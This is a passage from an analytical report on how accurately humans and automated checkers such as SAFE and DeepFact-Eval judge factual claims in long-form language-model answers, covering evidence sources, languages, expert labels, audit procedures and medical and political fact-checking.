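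Under the question they were asked, the freelancers were right about those 440. Crediting the disputes to them cuts SAFE's lead from 16 points to between 10 and 11. The range is enormous, however:

| Share of rejected claims that were true on the web | SAFE's lead |
|---|---|
| 2% (bottom of the interval) | about 15 points |
| 10% (the three claims in 30) | 10 to 11 points |
| 27% (top of the interval) | 1 to 2 points |

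Based on the only direct check of the freelancers' rejections, the evidence base could therefore explain anything from almost none of SAFE's lead to almost all of it. The calculation also assumes that ChatGPT's claims about obscure people represent the whole dataset. The test with two evidence bases suggests a larger effect, but it exaggerates what the freelancers were missing because it reduces Wikipedia to a single article.

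A cleaner estimate needs a measurement that the 2024 comparison lacked. Write $A$ for accuracy against the verdicts of adjudicators who can use the whole web. Then

$$A_{\text{SAFE, web}} - A_{\text{people, Wikipedia}} = \big(A_{\text{SAFE, web}} - A_{\text{people, web}}\big) + \big(A_{\text{people, web}} - A_{\text{people, Wikipedia}}\big).$$

The left side is the 16-point gap. On the right, the first bracket is the difference between SAFE and people with the same evidence, and the second is what people gain from having the web. Calculating either bracket requires knowing how accurate people with web access would be on the same claims, which nobody measured. The students' labels can't be used to find this, because they cover different biographies and were themselves the standard for accuracy.

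Researchers could measure the effect of the evidence source by giving several hundred of the 2023 claims to new annotators with equal pay and time. Half the annotators would use a saved copy of Wikipedia and half the open web. A model would check the same claims under both conditions. Adjudicators who didn't know where each verdict came from would then judge every claim twice, once against Wikipedia and once against the web, including claims on which all the checkers agreed.

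Pavlíček and colleagues show one way to test how the collection searched affects automated fact-checkers. They kept the judging model and the amount of text it could read fixed, and changed only the collection, from small sets of selected passages to full collections that included some 20 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points on the same 293 claims. They also saved the passages behind each verdict, so they could tell whether evidence was missing or misread. Recording which pages human annotators opened would make it possible to do the same for them.

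A cheaper first step would be to rerun SAFE on the original claims, with its search limited to a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia, and compare its verdicts with the freelancers' existing labels. If agreement rose well above 72%, the web evidence probably caused many of the original disputes. If agreement barely changed, the more likely causes would be mistakes by SAFE or the freelancers, or disagreements over which claims were irrelevant.

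## Rare people and languages other than English

Gaps in Wikipedia matter most for obscure people and for languages with small editions. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, count about 6.8 million Wikipedia articles in English and 80,000 in Swahili. Models also make more mistakes about such people and in such languages, so a low score can result from errors in the answer, missing evidence or mistakes by the checker.

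### Scores for obscure people

Min and colleagues' 2023 study sorted people into five levels of fame. The lowest covered anyone with fewer than 100 mentions in Wikipedia and fewer than 100 page views, and the highest began at 100,000. ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer.

Although PerplexityAI could search the web, its score fell by half in relative terms between the best-known and least-known people, and by 64% when whole sentences were scored. Earlier researchers had found that models with a search tool answered short questions about rare subjects almost as well as questions about common ones. The results probably differ because a short question needs one fact, which a single page can supply, while a biography needs dozens.

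Human annotators gave these verdicts, so errors by an automated checker didn't contribute to the fall. Gaps in Wikipedia can't explain most of it either. Even if 27% of the failed claims were true, the highest share consistent with Min and colleagues' web check of 30 claims, ChatGPT's 16% would rise only to about 39%. So ChatGPT did invent far more about obscure people, though the exact figures are rough because each level contained only about 37 people.

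### The same checker on two writers

An automated checker could make the same fall look much smaller. Let $p$ be an answer's real factual precision, $t$ the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and $u$ the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts. Its estimate of the answer's precision is then

$$\hat{p} = p\,t + (1-p)\,u.$$

*An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Vu, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) gives realistic values for $t$ and $u$. Google's Gemini Pro checked claims from Spanish biographies it had written, and its verdicts were compared with those of native speakers who could use the whole internet. With Google Search, Gemini accepted 89% of the supported claims and 45% of the unsupported ones. With eight passages from a Spanish Wikipedia page, it accepted 73% and 18%. The table applies these rates to two writers, one with ChatGPT's precision on famous people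 and the other with its precision on obscure people.

| Checker's evidence | Real precision | Estimated precision | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 80% | 80.2% | 82% |
| Google Search | 16% | 52.0% | 60% |
| Wikipedia passages | 80% | 62.0% | 75% |
| Wikipedia passages | 16% | 26.8% | 81% |

Out of 100 claims about famous people, the Google version wrongly accepts nine and wrongly rejects nine. These errors cancel out, so its estimate of the share of correct claims is almost exact. Out of 100 claims about obscure people, it wrongly accepts 38 and wrongly rejects two. The share of correct claims actually falls by 64 points from famous to obscure people, but the Google version measures a fall of 28 points and the Wikipedia version a fall of 35.

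The Google version gives more correct verdicts than the Wikipedia version on famous people, but fewer on obscure people. A checker's accuracy on one set of answers therefore does not reliably predict its accuracy on a set with a different share of errors.

The example assumes that $t$ and $u$ stay the same for obscure people, which is unlikely because searches about them return different material. The 45% is also less certain than the 89%, since only 17% of the Spanish claims were unsupported.

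### When the search finds nothing, or the wrong person

The 2023 annotators could quickly reject a claim that a short Wikipedia page did not mention, and they were usually right to, because models invent so much about obscure people. The high share of false claims also makes careless work hard to detect, since a worker who rejected every claim about an obscure person would still have matched a careful worker on most of them.

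An automated checker has the same problem when its search returns nothing useful. Min and colleagues examined 30 errors by their ChatGPT-based checker, and in 70% of them the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. In another 17%, other passages distracted the model from the right one.

A model without clear evidence may guess from what it associates with a name. Three of Min and colleagues' checkers accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. One had retrieved passages from Wikipedia, which describes him as a Canadian architect. The researchers blame the model's association of his name with that nationality.

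Guessing can also produce correct verdicts. Vu and colleagues inspected 180 cases in which GPT-4, given passages from Wikipedia, disagreed with native-speaking annotators. In 100 of them, GPT-4 went beyond the passages and reached a verdict that other sources showed was correct. In 23, it went beyond the passages and made something up. All 100 correct verdicts counted as errors because the annotators had to rely on Wikipedia.

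A checker that uses Google can also find a better-known person with the same name. It then accepts false claims that are true of the namesake, and may reject true claims that conflict with the namesake's life. The FActScore estimator avoids this by reading only the subject's own Wikipedia page. People make this mistake too, and one disagreement between the 2023 annotators came from confusing Carlos Alfonso with Carlos J. Alfonso. How often this happens with obscure people is unknown, because the published error counts do not list these errors separately.

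### A Japanese test with a date and a list of sources

JSFactCheckBench, by Niwa and colleagues, tests fact-checking in Japanese and on material other than biographies. Two models drawn at random from a pool of eleven answered each of its 85 questions about misleading information on social media. Another model split the 170 answers into claims and rewrote each claim to make sense on its own. Removing duplicates and unintelligible claims left 1,913.

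For each claim, a model wrote a search query and the researchers kept up to ten pages from the top 30 Google results. Three native speakers from a professional annotation company read the question, the answer and the pages, and stopped once they could decide. Each spent about three minutes per claim. Two more annotators later relabelled 50 claims using the passages that the first three had cited, and all the sets of labels agreed on 94% of them.

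The researchers kept only pages from an approved list of 1,397 web domains, which covers four groups:

- government, universities, companies and other organisations whose Japanese web addresses require proof of identity
- 73 members of the newspaper publishers' association
- companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange
- sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites at least twice on pages about politics, incidents, disasters and elections

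They excluded blogs because it is often unclear who is responsible for them, and two fact-checking sites because those might have stated the verdict directly.

Because of the list, a claim that only a blog confirms gets "not enough information". So does a claim confirmed only in a PDF or behind a login, because the researchers excluded those as well. This label went to 29% of claims, usually because the approved pages did not settle them. All but two claims had at least one approved page, and the average was more than nine. Excluding uncheckable statements, the answers' factual precision is 53% if unsettled claims count as failures and 79% if they are left out.

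A lack of evidence counts in favor of claims that something has not happened. One such claim was that the Japan Meteorological Agency had not announced that extreme heat would begin in April 2024. Annotators marked claims like this supported if none of the pages mentioned an announcement. A shorter list of sources would make these claims more likely to be marked supported, and most other claims less likely.

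Each verdict applies as of the day the researchers collected the evidence, unless the claim names another time. Of the 85 questions, 21 have answers that could change within a year, such as whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app. Another 18 have answers that could change over a longer period. Two annotators who check such a claim a few months apart can reach opposite verdicts and both be right. A model that relies on its training data may also judge the claim as of an earlier date.

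Giving the models the date changed their macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1) by up to 0.063. The change was statistically significant for three of the six models. One model, Qwen3-Swallow, scored slightly lower with the date in most conditions.

All six models did worse on direct answers than on supplementary claims. The table gives their accuracy when they read the page that the annotators had cited:

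| Model | Direct answers | Supplementary claims | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 56.3% | 68.7% | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 69.7% | 75.4% | 5.7 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 71.0% | 74.6% | 3.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 64.8% | 72.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 74.7% | 4.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 67.0% | 77.0% | 10.0 |

The gap in accuracy between direct answers and supplementary claims is significant for Llama-3.1-Swallow, Mistral-Nemo-Ja and Sonnet 5. Both kinds of claim have almost the same mix of verdicts, so the mix cannot be the cause of the gap. Sonnet 5 had the best overall accuracy but one of the worst on direct answers. Supplementary claims outnumber direct answers by about 2.5 to 1, so they count for more in overall accuracy.

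The models' scores also depended on the text they received. With the passage that settled the claim, all six scored within 0.08 of each other. When they had to find that passage in up to ten pages, the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew to 0.25. Adding the question and the full answer lowered the scores of all four open models. With these added, LLM-jp-4 marked 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%, although its instructions were to judge the claim alone.

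Niwa and colleagues used the annotators' verdicts as the reference labels, the models read pages that someone else had collected, and no crowd workers took part, so the study did not compare people with machines. The models struggled with these claims, but crowd workers may struggle as much.

### Changing the language of the evidence

Chataigner and colleagues applied the FActScore method to 19 languages. They chose 485 people with Wikipedia pages in all of them, had six open models write the biographies and used Mistral-7B, a small open model, to give the verdicts. Of their three set-ups, the first asked for the biography in English and the other two in the target language. In the first two, GPT-4 translated the biography into English and Mistral compared it with English Wikipedia. In the third, Mistral compared the original text with Wikipedia in the same language. The figures are average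 factual precision, with a penalty for biographies of ten claims or fewer. The language groups reflect how much text each language has on the web.

| Languages | Request in English, English Wikipedia | Request in the language, English Wikipedia | Request in the language, its own Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.7% | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| High-resource, such as Spanish and Chinese | 70.2% | 69.3% | 58.5% |
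| Medium-resource, such as Arabic and Hindi | 64.7% | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Low-resource, such as Bengali and Swahili | 56.9% | 47.6% | 44.4% |

The last two columns give scores for the same biographies. Switching from English Wikipedia to the native edition lowered scores by 11 points in the high-resource group and by 13 or 14 in the medium-resource group. The low-resource group dropped only three points, which is little more than noise, because the English scores differ by a point and a half between the two columns and should be identical.

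Part of the drop comes from shorter native-language pages and part from Mistral, which had to read languages other than English only in the third set-up. Mistral often translated claims into English without being told to. Chataigner and colleagues could not separate these causes because they had no human labels in the other languages, and they recommend creating such labels.

Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-FAct*, also translated answers into English before checking them. They tested the method by translating the human-labelled biographies from 2023 into eight languages and running their checker on the translations. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.80 to 0.84, about as well as for the English originals, and the average error was at most four points. The test shows that the claims keep their meaning when translated out of English and back, but not how well the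 method works on a biography originally written in Korean or on a local politician with no English page.

To study such cases, Shafayat and colleagues replaced English Wikipedia with translated articles from other language editions. The estimates got worse as the articles got shorter. French, Spanish and German worked fairly well, while Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic had larger errors. For one group of people with pages in both Swahili and English, the translated Swahili articles averaged 866 words and the English ones about 5,000. Combining all eight non-English editions brought the error close to zero, but this does not help when the only article is short.

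*Multi-FAct* and the 19-language study both rely on human labels in English. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages* covers 30 languages with a detection model trained on translated English data. Its researchers labelled test data by hand in five of the languages, all high-resource. Estimates from this data matched those from model-labelled data, and the researchers took this as grounds for using such data in other languages. This is reasonable when labels are scarce, but a model's labels are most likely to be wrong in the languages where no one checked them.

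### Native speakers against a search engine

Vu and colleagues come closest to comparing crowd workers with a machine outside English. They hired two native speakers each for Spanish, Arabic and Bengali and paid them $15 to $25 an hour. Agreement between the two speakers, measured by kappa, was 0.80 for Spanish, 0.73 for Arabic and 0.80 for Bengali. The workers judged every claim about 32 people per language, some local and some international, using Wikipedia in that language, English Wikipedia and the whole internet.

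Spanish and Arabic Wikipedia gave more accurate verdicts than English Wikipedia on well-known local figures. English Wikipedia was better for little-known international figures in Spanish and for all international figures in Arabic. In Bengali, English Wikipedia was better for every group, including local figures. The workers found support for 61% of GPT-4's Bengali claims on a single Bengali page and for 97.5% on the internet. Someone who saw only the first figure would conclude that GPT-4 had invented more than a third of its claims.

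Vu and colleagues treated the verdicts the workers reached using the internet as the reference labels. The table gives the accuracy of workers with one native Wikipedia page, Gemini Pro with 20 passages from such a page, and Gemini with Google Search. The last column gives the accuracy a checker would get by accepting every claim.

| Language | Writer | Workers, Wikipedia page | Gemini, Wikipedia page | Gemini, Google | Accept everything |
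|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Gemini | 91.9% | 77.3% | 83.2% | 82.9% |
| Spanish | GPT-4 | 90.1% | 78.5% | 89.9% | 97.3% |
| Arabic | Gemini | 90.8% | 79.9% | 80.3% | 69.2% |
| Arabic | GPT-4 | 89.7% | 81.1% | 86.3% | 90.5% |
| Bengali | Gemini | 74.1% | 69.1% | 86.8% | 82.0% |
| Bengali | GPT-4 | 62.7% | 65.7% | 87.8% | 97.5% |

When native speakers and Gemini both used a Wikipedia page, the speakers beat Gemini by 9 to 15 points in Spanish and Arabic. In Bengali, they were five points ahead on one writer's claims and three behind on the other's, probably because the page was too short to help either much. When Gemini used Google, it beat the speakers in Bengali by 13 and 25 points, but they were still limited to a Wikipedia page.

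Each comparison gave one side an advantage. The workers' Wikipedia verdicts were scored against their own internet verdicts, so any strictness or leniency they brought to both counted as correct. In Bengali, Gemini had web access and the people it outperformed did not, as in the 2024 comparison. On GPT-4's claims, no checker in any of the three languages did better than accepting every claim would have, so high accuracy there is little evidence that a checker can find errors.

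No one in these studies adjudicated disagreements between crowd workers and an automated checker in a language other than English. The 2024 comparison is the closest evidence on obscure people in English, but the press accounts give a single win rate for SAFE across all levels of fame.

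## Specialist subjects and experts as the standard

The reference labels described so far came from freelancers, students, paid native speakers or the researchers themselves. Domain experts are the obvious alternative for specialist subjects, and critics of the 2024 comparison wanted to see them used. Huang and colleagues tested how reliable such experts are by mixing claims with known answers into the work they assigned.

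### Specialists checking their own subjects

Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. They chose students over professors because professors in a pilot had broader knowledge but were often worse at catching small details. Each student needed a first-author, peer-reviewed paper in the area. The students each wrote six research questions, received a report on each question from an AI research system, and picked the three reports they felt most confident checking.

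The reports were too long to check in full, so the researchers sampled about 40 sentences from each. They favored sentences that were central to the report's argument or that an automated checker had flagged as doubtful. They treated each sentence as one claim, which fails if any part of it fails.

Of the 621 claims in the test set, 143 were hidden test claims. The researchers had planted an error in 120 of these. In one, they swapped the names of two papers, so each was credited with the other's finding about antibiotic resistance genes. In another, they changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A third concerned 245 Duolingo learners, and they changed persistence from one of the factors associated with better listening scores to the primary factor. The other 23 were narrow, cited statements that a model and then a person had checked against the source.

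The students knew that their batches contained tests and that full pay depended on passing them. Working alone, they judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%), although they had reported high confidence in their verdicts. Huang and colleagues attribute these errors to the length of the reports and the need to combine several sources. In their pilot, attention faded over long sessions, and a single hard claim could take hours to check.

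The 60.8% mostly measures how often specialists overlooked an altered sentence, because 84% of the test claims were planted errors. Someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%. The specialists missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they got right.

The specialists were probably more accurate on ordinary claims. Of the 501 claims without a planted error, 27% were unsupported, which is about 28% of the 478 that were not tests. If the specialists accepted 21 of the 23 true test claims, they caught 66 of the 120 planted errors, or 55%. At those rates, they would be right on about 81% of ordinary claims, but accepting every claim would score 72%, and the specialists would still miss almost half of the errors.

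### Auditing a model's evidence

Huang and colleagues then tried a different role for the specialists, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. An automated checker gives a verdict and its reasons for every claim.
2. Where the verdict differs from the current label, the checker's reasons and evidence go to an auditor.
3. The auditor compares them with the reasons behind the current label and changes the label only if the checker's case is stronger.
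4. The researchers score the checker against the revised labels.

The specialists first audited SmolAgents, an open-source research agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then audited DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, running on GPT-4.1 and later on GPT-5. Accuracy on the hidden test claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

The published breakdown of who corrected whom adds up to the accuracy after the first audit. Multiplying the shares by 143 gives the number of claims:

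| Specialist before | Model | Specialist after | Share | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |

The model corrected the specialists on 22.4% of the claims and misled them on 2.8%. The second figure is low partly because the model had few chances to mislead them. The specialists were initially right and the model wrong on only 23 claims, and the specialists switched to the model's answer on four of those, or 17%.

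Exactly one of the two was right on 63 claims, and the specialists ended up on the correct side in 51 of these (81%). If they had always adopted the model's verdict, they would have been right on 40 of the 63, and on 73% of all the test claims instead of 80%. So they did weigh the evidence, at least in this round.

The audit could not correct the 16 claims that both the specialists and the model got wrong. The specialists were wrong on 56 claims and the model on 39. If their errors were unrelated, about 15 would overlap by chance, which is very close to the 16 observed. By contrast, the freelancers who checked the 2023 biographies seem to have repeated most of each other's errors. The model was useful here largely because it got different claims wrong. A second specialist might have been less useful, since in the pilot specialists with even slightly different expertise often deferred to the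 first.

Some of the improvement may have come from specialists looking at a claim twice. No specialists rechecked their verdicts without seeing a model's evidence, so the study can't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of a second look.

Huang and colleagues also simulated auditing only a random share of the disputes in each round. Accuracy after three rounds was 76.2% when they audited a quarter of the disputes and 89.5% when they audited three quarters. Requiring an automated auditor to agree with the specialist before a label changed made little difference, raising accuracy from about 86% to 88% in the second round and lowering it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third.

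Models could also do the auditing. One checker compared its own verdict with another's and chose between them, and every pairing was more accurate than the audited checker alone. It made little difference whether the stronger model audited the weaker one or the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does.

### Why snippets fail on research reports

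After the third audit, Huang and colleagues scored several checkers, all running on GPT-4.1, on the 621 claims. They merged "inconclusive" and "contradictory" into "unsupported". Precision and recall refer to the "supported" verdict.

| Checker | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 67.7% | 51.2% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% |
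| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% |

With the planted errors counted, about 60% of the claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have been more accurate than the first four checkers. Those checkers are still better at finding errors, since accepting every claim finds none. About three quarters of the claims SAFE accepted were supported, but it rejected most of the supported claims.

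Search snippets are poor evidence for claims that have to be checked against several papers. One report included the claim that exact-match scores work less well for long answers than for short ones. DeepFact-Eval accepted it by combining papers that use these scores for short answers with papers showing that similar word-matching measures track human judgement poorly on long ones. A checker that read only snippets would probably have rejected the claim, because it would have found pages on the right topic but no sentence confirming it.

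The scoring rule also hurt these checkers. SAFE, VeriScore, Factcheck-GPT and FIRE judge small claims, so Huang and colleagues combined their verdicts and failed a whole sentence if any part failed. If a checker accepts each supported part with probability $t$, and its errors are independent, a fully supported sentence with $n$ parts passes with probability

$$P(\text{sentence passes}) = t^{\,n}.$$

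With $t = 0.8$ and four parts, that is 41%, about the same as SAFE's recall. A checker that is right on four out of five supported details would therefore score poorly on long sentences. The specialists used the same rule, so it's a fair definition of a correct sentence, but the 27.5-point gap between SAFE and DeepFact-Eval overstates the difference in their verdicts on single facts.

GPT-Researcher, an agent the researchers adapted for fact-checking, had the opposite fault. It accepted nearly every supported claim, but a third of the claims it accepted were unsupported. DeepFact-Eval made subtler mistakes. It accepted a sentence that listed Natural Questions among sets of questions that require several steps of reasoning, although most of its questions need only one. It also accepted a claim that some researchers had trained a dedicated scoring model, because a later paper reported it. The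 specialist who labelled the claim had checked the original work, which used existing language models instead.

DeepFact-Eval's lead over GPT-Researcher is unlikely to depend on a few reports. When Huang and colleagues resampled the 15 reports, the lead averaged 14.7 points, with a 95% interval from 7.4 to 23.3.

### When the scored checker helped to write the labels

A more serious problem is that DeepFact-Eval supplied the challenges in the second and third audits. Wherever a specialist accepted one of its revisions, the label now matches its verdict by construction. The audits did not use SAFE or VeriScore to challenge labels, so if either was right where the label was wrong, its verdict counted as an error.

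Huang and colleagues say they held no further audits because no rival beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden test claims. This is their best defence, since the researchers set the correct answers before any checker saw the claims. But it is more limited than it seems, because 84% of the claims are errors, which favours a checker that leans towards "unsupported".

The researchers did not tell the specialists how good each model was, and also warned them in the instructions that both their own verdicts and the model's could be wrong. About a month after the last audit, the specialists went through the ordinary claims again and gave the same verdict 92.7% of the time. They also saw how the researchers had built the hidden test claims, and confirmed 99.3% of those answers. Neither check is very demanding. The specialists could see all the models' verdicts and reasons during the recheck, so a mistake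 that had persuaded them once could have done so again, and it is easier to confirm an error once someone has pointed it out.

For future versions, Huang and colleagues plan to publish a log of every accepted change and to report scores for a named version of the labels. An audit will start only when a new checker beats the current labels on the hidden test claims. Specialists will re-audit the set once changes affect more than 5% of the verdicts.

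### Older labels under audit

Huang and colleagues then ran DeepFact-Eval on three existing collections of labelled claims and audited the cases where it disagreed with the label. The audit raised its estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with abstracts, and from 82% to 93% on Factcheck-Bench, which consists of claims from model answers to general questions. As in the 2024 comparison, the audit covered only disagreements, so it could raise the checker's score but not lower it.

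SciFact provides the sentences behind each label, so the auditors could check whether those sentences justified it. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 cases, the abstract did not justify the label. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer is labeled as supported. The abstract reports no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but about twice the odds of the disease in carriers of one rare mutation, with wide uncertainty.

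For the other 17, experts compared the two sets of reasons without knowing the source of either. They sided with the original label in six cases and with DeepFact-Eval in four, and could not decide in seven. The 94.7% accuracy comes from counting DeepFact-Eval as correct on all 12 unjustified labels and, by applying the rate of four in ten, on seven of the other 17. But a label can be right even if the evidence attached to it is inadequate. Counting only the four cases that experts decided in DeepFact-Eval's favor would put accuracy at 86.7%. The audit is better evidence that SciFact has flawed labels than that the checker is 95% accurate.

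On Factcheck-Bench, DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 36 of 200 labels, and the researchers re-annotated the disputes themselves. They attributed 32 to noise in the labels. Crediting the checker with all 32 would give 98%, so the published 93% presumably credits it with 22 and not with the 10 that had no clear answer. One of these unclear claims called China's Olympic success since the 1980s "remarkable". In a plainer case, the original label rejected the statement that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy.

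ExpertQA provides the most direct test of expert labels. Experts wrote its questions, and annotators rated each sentence of the models' answers on a five-point scale. Huang and colleagues took 100 sentences rated "definitely correct" and 100 rated "definitely incorrect". DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from the labels on 90 of the 200, which is little better than chance. Fourteen of those 90 sentences were not checkable statements, such as advice to narrow down the question.

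Experts then re-annotated 30 of the other 76 disputes without seeing either verdict, and sided with DeepFact-Eval in 28. Even with so small a sample, the true share is probably above three quarters. One rating had accepted the claim that an in-memory database does not save data to disk, though many do. But the new experts could use search engines and language models, and if they relied on a model that makes the same mistakes as DeepFact-Eval, some of the 28 agreements may be shared errors. Huang and colleagues call this result less definitive than the one on SciFact because ExpertQA gives no reasons for its labels.

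### Medical answers

Medicine has professional qualifications and a large body of published guidance, so expert verdicts should work well there. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. They had instructed the model to insert an error in 140 of the answers. They split the answers into sections at line breaks and had medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers mark the sections that contained errors.

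These first annotators rarely marked anything. Among the 1,741 sections that contained claims and had at least two annotators, all the annotators agreed that there was an error in only six. GPT-5 then judged the same sections. Its prompt contained the question, the section and some of the surrounding answer, but no search results, so it was a simpler checker than SAFE. The researchers sent 834 sections for adjudication:

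| Reason for adjudication | Sections |
|---|---|
| The first annotators disagreed | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 reported an error | 389 |
| Everyone missed a deliberately inserted error | 35 |
| The first annotators reported an error and GPT-5 did not | 8 |

Two groups hired through Prolific adjudicated every section. The 21 general practitioners, whose credentials Prolific had verified, answered from their own knowledge. The 156 workers who had passed Prolific's fact-checking test had to look for a source. Cecil and Freedman call these workers fact-checkers, but in this report's terms they are screened crowd annotators, much like the freelancers of 2023.

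The doctors found errors in 692 sections (83%) and the fact-checkers in 596 (71%). A single first annotator had caught 21% of the errors the doctors found, and GPT-5 had caught 71%. The medical professionals among the first annotators caught 12%, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the professionals relied on memory, while the other two groups had to find at least one source per answer. The three groups did not judge the same sections, so the ranking is tentative.

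Part of the shortfall comes from a difference in instructions. The first annotators did not have to verify references, but the doctors' instructions counted a wrong or invented reference as a minor error. Of the sections where the doctors found errors, 21% had a comment about citations.

The doctors may also have deferred to the comments, some of which GPT-5 had written. In the initial review, they found an error in 65% of their judgements, said they would need to do research in 12%, and saw no error in 22%. If they had not found an error, they had to judge the section again on the assumption that the comments were correct. They then reported errors in almost all of the 12% and about a third of the 22%. So in roughly a fifth of all their judgements, they reported an error only after reading the comments. Even without these, they found errors in most of the pool.

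Agreement between adjudicators was poor. Two doctors judged 114 of the sections and gave the same verdict on 81%, but because nearly every section had errors, chance alone would produce almost as much agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows for many annotators, was only 0.05. Two fact-checkers agreed on 67% of the sections they both judged, and the same correction gives about 0.15. If a benchmark records one doctor's verdicts as the truth, its labels therefore depend on which doctor was chosen.

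GPT-5's score depended heavily on the choice of reference labels. If only the sections where the first annotators were unanimous are counted, 2% of the errors it reported were real, which Cecil and Freedman note would make it look unusable. Against the adjudicated labels, 90% of them were real.

That 90% has the same weakness as DeepFact-Eval's score, since many of the sections entered the pool through GPT-5's own reports. Cecil and Freedman measured how much this helped GPT-5 by running it nine more times and scoring the new verdicts against the existing labels. The share of reported errors that the labels confirmed fell to 81% or 82%, and the share of errors found fell by four to six points. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real errors that nobody adjudicated.

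Even if DeepFact-Eval gained a similar advantage from helping to write its labels, about eight or nine points on one measure, it would still be well ahead of SAFE. The two studies differ too much to correct for this exactly.

To see whether annotators missed errors elsewhere, Cecil and Freedman took 124 sections from MedExpert, another set of medical answers, where GPT-5 disagreed with the published labels. Doctors confirmed 51 of the 65 errors that only GPT-5 had reported (78%) and 32 of the 59 that only the labels had reported (54%). Some of the confirmed errors were trivial, such as a statement about stirrups during amniocentesis, which tests fluid from the womb, but others could cause harm, such as one about how much bleeding is normal afterwards. Cecil and Freedman warn that their definition of an error was broader than MedExpert's, so they do not present this as an audit of its labels.

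### Do people follow a wrong verdict?

The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study resisted most of the model's mistakes, but non-specialist readers may not. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports an experiment in which people judged political headlines with the help of a language model's fact-checks. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but participants became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. They believed true headlines less when the model had wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when the model's verdict was uncertain. Fact-checks written by people did improve participants' judgement.

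The experiment used an older model and short headlines, so its effect sizes may not carry over. Unlike the participants, the specialists also knew the subject and could compare two sets of reasons. An audit by crowd annotators might therefore produce a smaller gain, or introduce more of the model's errors, than the audit by PhD students did.

### Professional fact-checkers

The word "superhuman" implies a comparison with professional fact-checkers. The nearest evidence comes from posts on X, where users ask the chatbot Grok whether a claim is true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) summarises a study by Renault and colleagues in which three hired professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. With 188 posts, a difference of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance.

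An earlier version, *@Grok Is This True?*, covered 100 posts and was less favourable to the chatbots. On X, Grok's replies matched the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, both significantly below the 64.0% agreement between fact-checkers. When the researchers used versions of Grok through its API, its agreement with the fact-checkers was not significantly different from their agreement with each other.

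These results suggest that a chatbot may agree with a professional nearly as well as another professional does. They don't show that either is accurate. Two professionals agree on only about three posts in five, so one professional's verdict can't be assumed correct.

A larger test used the verdicts of a single organisation, the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's summary, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, researchers asked 15 language models to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 claims over 18 years. The models did poorly unless the researchers supplied selected evidence. The underlying paper, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), reports that reasoning and web search did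 not remove the need for such evidence.

The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A model that picks the rating next to PolitiFact's may have understood the facts but drawn the line between the two ratings in a different place, and PolitiFact's staff might not all draw it in the same place.

None of these comparisons used claims from long answers, so they leave open how a machine compares with professional fact-checkers on those.

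## Splitting the work by the model's confidence

Crowd annotators who are less accurate than an automated checker can still improve its results if they judge only the claims it is most likely to get wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used the checking model's own confidence to predict which claims those were. The model's verdict stood when its confidence was high, and crowd annotators decided the other cases.

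### The sentences, the model and the raters

Jain and colleagues tested 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. They counted a sentence as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate. Sophie Bridgers says in the talk *Scalable Oversight* that the team chose factual accuracy because it is a realistic safety problem and people already find it hard to judge, which leaves room for improvement.

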